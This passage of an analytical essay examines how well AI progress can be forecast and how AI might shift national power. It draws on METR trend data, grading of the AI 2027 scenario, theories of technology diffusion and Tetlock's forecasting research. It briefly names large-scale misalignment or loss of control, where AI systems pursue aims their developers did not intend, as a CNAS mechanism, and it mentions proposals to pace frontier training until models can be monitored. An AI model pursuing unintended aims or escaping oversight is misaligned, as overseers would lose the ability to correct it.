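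These results are encouraging, but they slightly overstate the method's accuracy. One of the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped was American nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 13% a year over the 20 years in their data. A forecaster in the 1960s would not have known to leave it out. Experts did badly on nuclear power too, underestimating American costs by a factor of about three for decades.

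Technologies that improve quickly are harder to forecast. Across the 53 technologies, volatility was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. For DNA sequencing, the fastest improver, volatility (K) was 0.83, so with 20 years of data, a five-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of eight. AI's volatility is probably closer to that of DNA sequencing than to that of solar panels.

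A geopolitical forecaster may care more about which country is ahead than about the frontier. Farmer and Lafond show how to calculate the chance that one technology will be cheaper than another at a given date, and the same method works for two countries. In an invented example, country A's AI is 30% better than country B's on some measure, both have improved at the same average rate for 20 years, and each has a K of 0.15. A's lead is 0.26 in logs. After five years the gap has a standard deviation of 0.375 × √2 = 0.53, so B has about a 31% chance of being ahead. This assumes the two countries' shocks are independent. If B can copy A's methods, their shocks will be correlated and B will be less likely to overtake A, though A's lead may also shrink.

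### When the drift changes

Small differences in growth rate compound quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a human professional would need for the software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it would grow 35-fold in three years, but if it doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold over the same period.

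In November 2026 METR found a much sharper break in another series, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI had published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Log-perplexity, the form of loss that OpenAI used, fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A forecaster who extrapolated the first line in January 2026 would have missed this acceleration, despite having almost four years of steady data.

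The fast rate of progress may have a mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), written by a pseudonymous forum user, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, it should last only until the company has caught up. The argument relies on outsiders' guesses about OpenAI's training runs, but METR's data do not rule it out.

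Two broader measures of capability, the ECI and MCI indices, also show no break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on why the loss data break from the trend while these indices do not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as reasoning they write out before answering. A forecaster who looked only at loss would conclude that progress has sped up enormously, a change that does not appear in the indices.

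ECI, an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles, had its own break earlier. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that the index's top score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Only OpenAI's models began improving faster then, and Anthropic's had a similar break in late 2025. On this reading, each company got a single boost from the same kind of training at a different time, and the apparent industry-wide trend mostly reflected the progress of whichever company was in front.

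Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's evidence on AI research as a sign of a lasting feedback loop, in which more capable AI does more AI research, which produces more capable AI. He thinks this loop already speeds up research much more than he had expected. The drift in the random walk would then depend on the level already reached, and the past average would underestimate future progress. A one-off boost and a feedback loop can look alike for a year or two, but they lead to very different forecasts for 2030. Davidson's proposed test is whether progress would keep accelerating even if computing power were fixed.

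### The record on AI

AI forecasters have not been consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged their forecasts "just right" overall. In 2022 and 2023, however, language models improved faster than most experts had expected, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Researchers' long-range forecasts moved accordingly. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in one year, from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Good forecasters also revise their forecasts, but they should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. A jump this large suggests that many respondents had not thought hard about the question until ChatGPT's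 release prompted them to.

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, AI appears to have solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations of fluid flow. Some forecasters had expected such a result well before 2054. On a 2025 expert panel, a quarter of members gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve such a problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

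#### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and later graded its numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that overall progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. However, the group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which pushed the range back to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

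That 65% is an average that gives each category of prediction equal weight. The mean over the 15 individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category. This seems reasonable, because most of their uncertainty was about what a given amount of computing power can achieve. They also graded their own predictions, though they published every prediction and how they judged it.

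The scenario was too fast on coding tests and slightly too slow on revenue. It also overestimated the leading company's advantage, an error that matters more to governments than the other two. It put that company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead among the top American companies turned out to be zero to two months.

The group's expected dates moved later during 2025, then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Between the scenario's publication and October 2026, AI progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace the scenario projected, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

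#### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts. Many came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which puts the same questions to AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier geopolitical questions. The superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress most, and the experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, as developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18.

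The errors in detail, from the AI Futures Project, Todd and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, look like this:

| Who | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI-sized leader earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
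| Respondents to a survey on 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 81% | Too fast |
| The same respondents | 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Almost exact |
| The same respondents | 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by the end of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| Most of the panel | AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Too slow |
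| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |

Todd attributes his misses partly to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misread test scores. On the usual S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score.

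His results are good evidence that most people expected too little progress over those 18 months, but weaker evidence about whose forecasts to trust next. Because the questions were not independent, anyone who underestimated the general pace would have got most of them wrong, so a dozen misses may come from one mistake. Company leaders looked accurate because they were optimistic in a period of fast progress, and would have looked bad if it had been slow. Superforecasters often start from how frequently similar changes have happened before, which works well for coups and elections but poorly when a trend speeds up.

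Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on output and employment. Forecasters can be right about these economic effects even if they underestimate the technology.

Forecasters were also too sure of themselves, whichever way they leaned. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% confident contained the answer. On one question, about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer could have fallen inside more than half of them. Carlini points out in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* that this shows overconfidence even before anyone knows the result.

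### Which signals are robust

Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of signals used to forecast AGI. They give a high rating to trends in computing power and capital investment, and to the general shift towards earlier predicted dates. They give a medium rating to scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, and a low rating to specific dates and forecasts of economic effects.

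The ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it has predicted outcomes. Computing power rates highly because people can count chips and data centres. The computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Investment rates highly because companies are risking their own money. By 2025, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were together spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure.

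Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are unreliable because nobody has a track record of predicting it and because small changes in the assumptions can shift the date a lot. An influential 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power available for training with estimates of what the human brain uses, which vary by orders of magnitude. The model put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050, and later analyses that used newer trends in such models got about 2030. Forecasts of economic effects depend on the same uncertain assumptions and also on how quickly firms adopt AI, which economists and AI researchers disagree about.

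The high rating for earlier dates seems too generous. Surveys, prediction markets and models all moved in the same direction, but they were all responding to the same new AI systems, and many of the people involved read one another's work. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that these shared networks can produce shared errors. Investment has a similar problem, because the companies that spend the most also make the boldest forecasts, and they may be spending mainly because they fear a competitor will develop transformative AI first.

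Even computing power is only partly visible from outside, since a company's total capacity is easier to observe than how the company uses it. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI released in February 2025, but the group was very unsure.

A government may therefore learn less than it wants to from a robust signal such as a rival's chips and spending. These can show that the rival is making a serious effort, but not how good its next model will be, because a capable model requires more than computing power.

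### Decisions behind the trend

The signals that Sarma and colleagues consider most robust are largely records of decisions. Companies decide how much to spend on data centres, investors decide whether to lend them the money, and governments decide whether to grant permits and export licences. Sarma and colleagues mostly assume that investment will continue on its current path, but they list tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation among the things that could stop it, along with technical limits and shortages of computing power.

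Most of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data had thousands of producers and buyers whose choices partly cancelled out, so a forecaster could treat the remainder as noise. But a few companies account for most spending on frontier AI, and a single government could restrict several of them at once. A decision on that scale can change the drift for years. Nuclear power is a partial precedent, because the cost of making it safer contributed to its rising price.

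There is a more technical reason why a good record of extrapolation says little about the effects of policy. Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost fall steadily with time. (Chipmakers also used the original as a target.) Wright's law makes it fall with experience instead:

cost = a × Q^(−b)

where Q is the total number of units anyone has ever produced, a sets the initial level and b says how fast producers learn. With b = 0.32, each doubling of Q cuts the cost by about 20%. If Q doubles every two years, the cost falls by 20% every two years, exactly as it would under Moore's law with the right drift. As long as production keeps growing steadily, nobody can tell the two laws apart from the cost data.

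*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law on historical data and finds that their errors mostly had the same sign and a similar size. But if a government slows production so that the cumulative total doubles only every four years, Wright's law implies that a 20% fall in cost will take four years, while Moore's law still implies two. Even if both laws forecast equally well before the slowdown, they disagree about its effect on cost.

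AI companies are now discussing whether to slow down deliberately. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and promise not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures for setting the pace and says companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. If companies adopted such limits, the loss curve could flatten for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the science.

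Capabilities might keep improving even if companies agreed to limit pretraining loss. Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which companies train models to solve problems and write code. A company could hold its loss at the agreed limit and put its computing power into that stage. A forecaster would have to predict whether companies will agree to limits, whether they will keep to them, and how much progress will continue through other methods.

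The probability of fast progress in a forecast therefore includes a guess about policy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that governments or companies impose strict limits, and that fast progress has a probability of 0.2 with limits and 0.7 without them. The overall probability is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.6, the figure used in the earlier example of a military crisis. An investor who has no say over the limits can use 0.6. An official who is deciding whether to impose them needs the separate probabilities with and without limits, because the average would be misleading.

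## From technical capability to national power

A forecaster who knew when and in which country AGI would arrive would still not know which country would gain the most power from it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies worked out how to fight with it. Political scientists disagree about when inventors benefit and when imitators do. Some expect the inventor to gain the most if the invention creates an important new industry. Others focus on how widely a country's economy uses the technology, or on whether its military can reorganise around it.

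### Leading sectors and diffusion

According to the leading-sector view, a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries, such as textiles in the late eighteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth. While the lead lasts, its firms earn unusually high profits, which can pay for more research and for armed forces, and its rivals have to buy from it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who attributes the rise of past hegemons to a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". If this is right, the country with the best AI companies should gain power relative to its rivals.

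Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, disagrees in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a general purpose technology changes the balance between great powers by raising productivity across the economy, so the advantage goes to the country that spreads it fastest, even if another country invented it. Spreading it takes a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to a brewery or a shipyard. Ding thinks countries differ mainly in how well their education and training systems produce these engineers.

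Ding's main evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, which are discussed in a set of reviews, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). In the first, British trade associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanisation spread through many industries. In the second, Germany led in chemicals and had more celebrated scientists, but the United States became the leading economy as machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories. In the third, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further through the American economy, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

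Japan is the most useful case because the leading-sector view implied that it would overtake the United States, and it did not. But Kang, one of the reviewers, offers other explanations, namely Japan's smaller population and its failure to reform its economy. He adds that China, with four times as many people as the United States, needs only a quarter of American output per person to have an economy of the same size.

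Ding replies that size alone is a poor measure of power, because a populous country must spend much of its output on its people's welfare and on domestic security. He prefers to combine GDP with GDP per person. Multiplying the two, with the United States set at 1 for each, gives Japan a score of about 0.71 × 0.85 = 0.60 at its peak in the early 1990s. China, whose GDP is about 65% of America's, scores about 0.65 × 0.16 = 0.10. Even if its GDP equalled America's, China would score only 0.25. That seems too low for a country that could then spend as much as the United States on data centres, ships and missiles, so Kang's point about size is still partly right.

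Drezner objects that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be general purpose. This is less of a problem for AI, which already has uses in most industries. Wei and Solingen raise a more serious problem for forecasters, which is that Ding does not specify in advance which institutions spread a technology well. Ding accepts this and notes that these institutions have changed over time, from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees. Counting computer science graduates may therefore be a poor way to predict who will spread AI fastest, especially if AI takes over much of the programming.

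### Why the military effects of electricity came late

Ding and Dafoe (2021) extend the argument to war in *Engines of Power*. They expect a general purpose technology to strengthen armed forces over decades, through many separate, mostly unglamorous improvements and through the factories that supply the military. They also expect the gains to go mainly to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology, because civilian industry has most of the expertise and investment.

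Electricity is a case study in how long a new technology can take to have its full effect. American factories got less than 5% of their power from electric motors in 1899 and 55% in 1919, but productivity didn't rise sharply until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Armed forces were no faster to adopt electrical technology. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had radio by 1900, but Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

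Forecasts of electricity's military effects were poor at the time. Many people expected electric rays that would destroy armies in a single strike. In 1904 Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who did much to electrify the American fleet, wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ten years later, warships could hardly operate without it. Few people foresaw that electricity's greatest contributions to war would be communications and mass production. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories, which relied on cheap electric power, were producing 30,000 a year.

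Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test whether civilian industry matters. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, and its electric mines were good enough that the Japanese came to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical company, and when the First World War cut off imports, its industry could not make the transformers and instruments it had been buying abroad. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted detailed Russian marching orders and captured about 100,000 men.

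Poverty or officers' dislike of new technology might also explain Russia's lag, so Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which have few civilian uses and need a much narrower set of skills. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones. The comparison is clever, but it does not completely isolate the effect of industry. The navy ran the submarines, while the army lost at Tannenberg, and the two services may have differed in leadership and training as well as in how much they depended on electrical firms.

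If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its largest military effects will come in the 2050s, about forty years after the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe mention some evidence that general purpose technologies now take less time to raise productivity, so these effects may come sooner even if their theory is right.

### Armed forces that can reorganise

Armies backed by similar industry can get very different results from the same technology. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains this with his adoption-capacity theory, which holds that adopting a military innovation has financial and organisational requirements. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) applies the theory to AI. The financial requirement depends on how much each unit costs and whether commercial firms already make the underlying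 technology. The organisational requirement depends on how far the innovation disrupts what a force considers its main task or threatens the status of its leading officers. Expensive innovations that fit existing routines favour rich, established powers, while cheap but disruptive ones give newer powers a chance to overtake them.

Aircraft carriers were expensive and disruptive. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it wanted carriers mainly for aircraft that would spot targets for its battleships. American and Japanese officers were less committed to battleships and saw that a carrier could strike on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

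#### Tanks in 1940

Germany's 1940 campaign in France shows how much organisation can matter when equipment is similar. Germany attacked on 10 May with about 2,400 tanks. France alone had more than 3,000, and its best models had thicker armour and stronger guns than most German ones.

The French army had assigned many of its tanks to infantry support battalions, and it formed its first heavy armoured divisions only in 1940. Most French tanks had no radio, and in most the commander also had to load and fire the gun. The German army concentrated its tanks in ten armoured divisions, each with its own motorised infantry, artillery and engineers. Almost every German tank had a radio, so commanders could redirect a whole unit during a battle. Seven of these divisions advanced through the Ardennes forest, crossed the river Meuse and reached the Channel on 20 May, which cut off the strongest Allied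 armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

This fits Horowitz's theory quite well. French generals had won the previous war with carefully planned battles built around artillery, and their army of short-service conscripts suited that approach. Independent tank divisions needed more professional soldiers and gave junior commanders more freedom. The Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany to 100,000 soldiers and banned it from having tanks, so when it rearmed in the 1930s it had fewer old units to protect.

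However, the result also depended on one decision about where to attack. Until February 1940, Germany planned to attack mainly further north, in Belgium, where the best French forces were heading. Under that plan, the same tanks and divisions might have produced a long stalemate. A forecaster who had correctly judged in 1939 that Germany was better at using tanks would still have had little reason to expect France to fall in six weeks.

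#### Two futures for military AI

Horowitz is unsure how quickly AI will spread between countries. Training an advanced system takes a lot of computing power, but the trained system is software and easy to copy. If armed forces can use much the same AI as shops and banks, it should spread quickly and leave the inventor with only a short lead. If the most important military uses come from secret defence research or need enormous computing power, the United States and China should gain the most.

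Some military uses of AI hardly disrupt an existing force. Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, saves analysts' time without threatening anyone's career. Large swarms of cheap drones could be more disruptive because they could make pilots and expensive aircraft less important. Horowitz gives the example of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, which the US military declined to fund.

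He wrote about narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, before most people had used a language model. The organisational part of his theory still applies well because it concerns officers and budgets more than algorithms.

### What the accounts imply for AI

The three theories suggest different winners:

| Account | United States | China | Middle powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading sectors | Gains most while its companies have the best models | Gains little unless it overtakes, or dominates another new industry such as robotics | Fall behind, except where they control a bottleneck, as Taiwan does with chips |
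| Diffusion | Gains most if its engineers spread AI through ordinary firms | Could catch up with weaker models if its firms adopt AI faster | Can grow richer with foreign models, but most are too small to become great powers |
| Adoption capacity | Can afford almost anything, but may cling to crewed aircraft and large ships | Can also afford a lot, and has less experience with carriers to protect | Gain if military AI is cheap and commercial, and lose if it is expensive or secret |

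Horowitz sees particular opportunities for rich countries that are short of soldiers, such as Australia and Israel. RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What It Can* (2025) argues that middle powers are unlikely to become superpowers, because computing power, AI companies and research universities are concentrated in the existing ones. Both claims may be true, since a middle power can build a much better army without becoming a superpower.

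#### Measures of the balance

The United States is clearly ahead at the frontier of AI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years. The best Chinese models, many of them open-weight (free for anyone to download and run), trail the best American ones by several months or more.

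China is stronger in some of the inputs. Domestic chips made up 41% of its AI chip market in 2025, whereas the American company Nvidia held at least 90% before 2023. The shift is partly due to American export controls, whose terms have changed repeatedly. China also added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American companies struggle to get enough power for new data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites an estimate that China produced over 35% of publications in top journals in 2022, more than the United States or the European Union.

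The evidence on adoption is harder to interpret. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and takes this as a sign that China's strategy of spreading AI widely is working. But downloads measure which models developers try, and many of those developers are outside China. Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. On Ding's theory, this raises American productivity, even though it gives Alibaba more influence.

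The Chinese state's AI Plus programme aims to bring AI into domestic manufacturing, health care and government services. The robot maker Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The programme and the robot production show that China is serious about using AI, but not how much its firms gain from it. In 2024, Ding judged that the United States was better placed because its firms had adopted more software and it had a broader base of engineers. His evidence predates most of the Chinese push, and Chan's is mostly about strategy and supply, so neither settles which economy now benefits more from AI.

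### Gains and losses from AGI

Success with AI can also weaken a country. CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China. The first three are faster economic growth with greater capacity to produce goods, more influence over what people around the world read and believe, and new military capabilities. The fourth is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, where AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. The fifth is the political effect of these changes at home and abroad.

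Each mechanism can work in more than one direction. AGI could make an economy more productive but put so many people out of work that the government falls. If a government used AI to flood other countries with propaganda, those countries might stop buying its technology. A loss of control over AI might hurt the leading country first, or everyone at once. A forecast that includes only the first three mechanisms, and counts them as gains, is therefore likely to overestimate how much the leading country benefits.

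The incentives a lead creates also change as AGI approaches. A state that thinks its rival is months from AGI has more reason to sabotage or steal from that rival than one that thinks AGI is decades away. CNAS separately considers the cases where only one state has AGI and where both do. China, however, seems to care less about AGI than Silicon Valley does. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as a whole, so a forecaster who compares the United States and China only by their distance from AGI may miss what Beijing is trying to do.

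The CNAS paper fairly calls its method "informed speculation". Its list is useful for choosing a forecast's branches, but gives little help with estimating their probabilities.

RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026), by the political scientist Michael Mazarr, attributes national advantage mainly to the characteristics of a society. In a RAND podcast about the paper, he compares Britain with France, whose scientists did just as much to advance early industrial technology. Britain had more private capital, more room for entrepreneurs and networks of engineers who experimented with new machines. It then spent 50 to 75 years reforming child labour, working conditions and politics, which made industrial society more bearable. Mazarr thinks governments will not have that long to adapt to AI.

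His framework comes from an earlier study of successful powers. That study identified seven qualities, which the Niskanen Center lists as national ambition, a unified identity, shared opportunity, an active state, effective institutions, a society that learns and adapts, and competitive diversity. AI can strengthen or weaken each of them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched American ones, many people in China wrote about it with national pride. But people who let AI do their thinking, or who expect it to take their jobs, may lose ambition.

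This is a useful corrective to counting chips, but it is hard to test. Almost any successful country can look ambitious and adaptable in hindsight, and Mazarr admits that a learning society is easier to recognise than to define. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests something closer to a measure: the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that adopts AI somewhat more slowly but avoids a major disaster could do better than faster adopters.

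### If AGI speeds up its own adoption

Electricity spread slowly because electricians were scarce and somebody had to redesign every factory. AGI could do much of the equivalent work for its own adoption. Many copies of it could rewrite a firm's software, retrain its staff and plan its new production line at the same time. Wei and Solingen ask whether this makes AI different from earlier technologies. If it does, a broad base of human engineers would matter much less. *National Power After AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that AI may change how nations create power. China's large population, for example, would be less of an advantage if computing power could replace workers.

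Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, claiming that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". Such an advantage might not require wide adoption. A state could use a few data centres to run a cyber weapon that disabled its rival's command systems, while most of its own firms still worked as before.

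One reply is that greater intelligence does not remove some obstacles. The US Navy had people who understood radio, but its captains resisted it because they did not want to take orders from shore. Power stations need permits and electrical transformers, and new machines take time to build. As an invented example, suppose a technology normally takes 20 years to spread through an economy, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast but does not speed up the other 20%. The whole process would then take 20 × (0.2 + 0.08) = 5.6 years. Even if the 80% took no time at all, the rest would take four years.

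Whether 5.6 years is slow enough depends on how long the lead lasts. A rival that starts six months late misses 2.5% of a transition that takes 20 years, about 9% of one that takes 5.6 years, and 50% of one that takes a year. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the lead lasts relative to the time the technology needs to take effect. Aschenbrenner's conclusion becomes more plausible if AI also speeds up AI research, because the leader might then extend its lead during adoption.

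Rivals will also try to shorten the lead. Chan describes campaigns by Chinese companies to distil American models by training weaker models on their outputs, though he thinks this helps only up to a point. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, and hold an exercise on when it might intervene to stop China from building AGI. Beijing could make the same plans.

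These replies are convincing against the idea that AGI would make one country economically dominant within a year or two. They are weaker against the possibility of a sudden military advantage based mainly on software, since it would need few new factories and the country that had it could keep it secret until using it.

### Evidence that would separate the accounts

A surge in American productivity would reveal little about which theory is right. The United States has both the best models and a deep supply of engineers, so Ding and the leading-sector theorists would both have expected it. China would be a better test. The leading-sector view would be hard to defend if AI made Chinese productivity grow faster while the country's best models stayed months behind. Ding's theory would face the same difficulty if Chinese firms adopted AI more widely and the United States still pulled ahead.

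Countries without leading AI companies, such as Singapore and Australia, may offer an even better comparison. They can use American or Chinese models. If their gains roughly track how widely their firms use AI, wherever the models come from, that supports the diffusion view, but if most of the gains go to the foreign companies that own the models, that supports the leading-sector view.

A forecaster can test adoption capacity by comparing armed forces that have access to similar software. Horowitz would expect a force that promotes AI specialists and gives up some of its crewed aircraft to improve more than a richer force that adds AI to its existing units. Forecasters might see this difference in exercises and wars, but they will not see it in budgets.

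The case for a decisive advantage would be stronger if the time between a capability's first appearance in a laboratory and its wide use fell from years to months, and if the leader's advantage grew during that time. A shrinking lead would weaken the case, even if AI kept improving quickly.

Some of this evidence may arrive late. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the 1990s. Governments will have to choose their policies on chips, training and military spending well before the figures show which theory was right.

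## Forecasting what governments will decide

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years measuring how well experts predict politics. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports forecasts he collected from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They gave probabilities for events mostly one to five years away, such as whether a leader would lose power or a government would change its policy. He compared their answers with forecasts from simple rules, such as assuming each kind of change would keep happening as often as it had in the past.

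The experts had trouble beating these rules on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Specialists did little better than experts from other fields, and everyone's accuracy fell for events further in the future. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the study did not show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, as popular accounts concluded. Experts who drew on several theories did better than those who explained most events with one big idea.

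In 2010 IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, launched a tournament to find better ways of collecting and combining political forecasts. The winner was Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, which had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026). The team trained its forecasters and selected the best 2% as superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that training improved accuracy by 8% to 12% and selecting superforecasters improved it by 25% to 40%. The British government's Cosmic Bazaar and RAND's forecasting initiative have since adopted similar methods.

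Most of the tournament's questions had answers within a year, which is a short time for planning around AI. Over slightly longer periods, specialist knowledge has not improved accuracy much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

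### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked two small groups to look 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last of their forecasts could not be checked until 2022. The 1988 group had 13 members, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 proliferation specialists and nine specialists in secession and border disputes. Each group estimated how likely 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, were to declare that they had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could give probabilities only in steps of ten percentage points.

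The results below come from Tetlock and colleagues and from their follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Measure | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| AUC, nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| AUC, borders, 5 years | About 0.86 | About 0.86 |
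| AUC, borders, 25 years | About 0.75 | About 0.75 |
| Brier score, nuclear weapons, all periods | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Brier score, borders, all periods | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists were much better than generalists at telling future nuclear powers from other countries. Over 25 years they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that went on to test, average chances of 71% to 75%, while generalists gave them 51% to 54%. Specialists gave Taiwan 1%, and generalists gave it 7%. When specialists put a country's chances above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. A government that acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the cases, with false alarms in 4% of the others.

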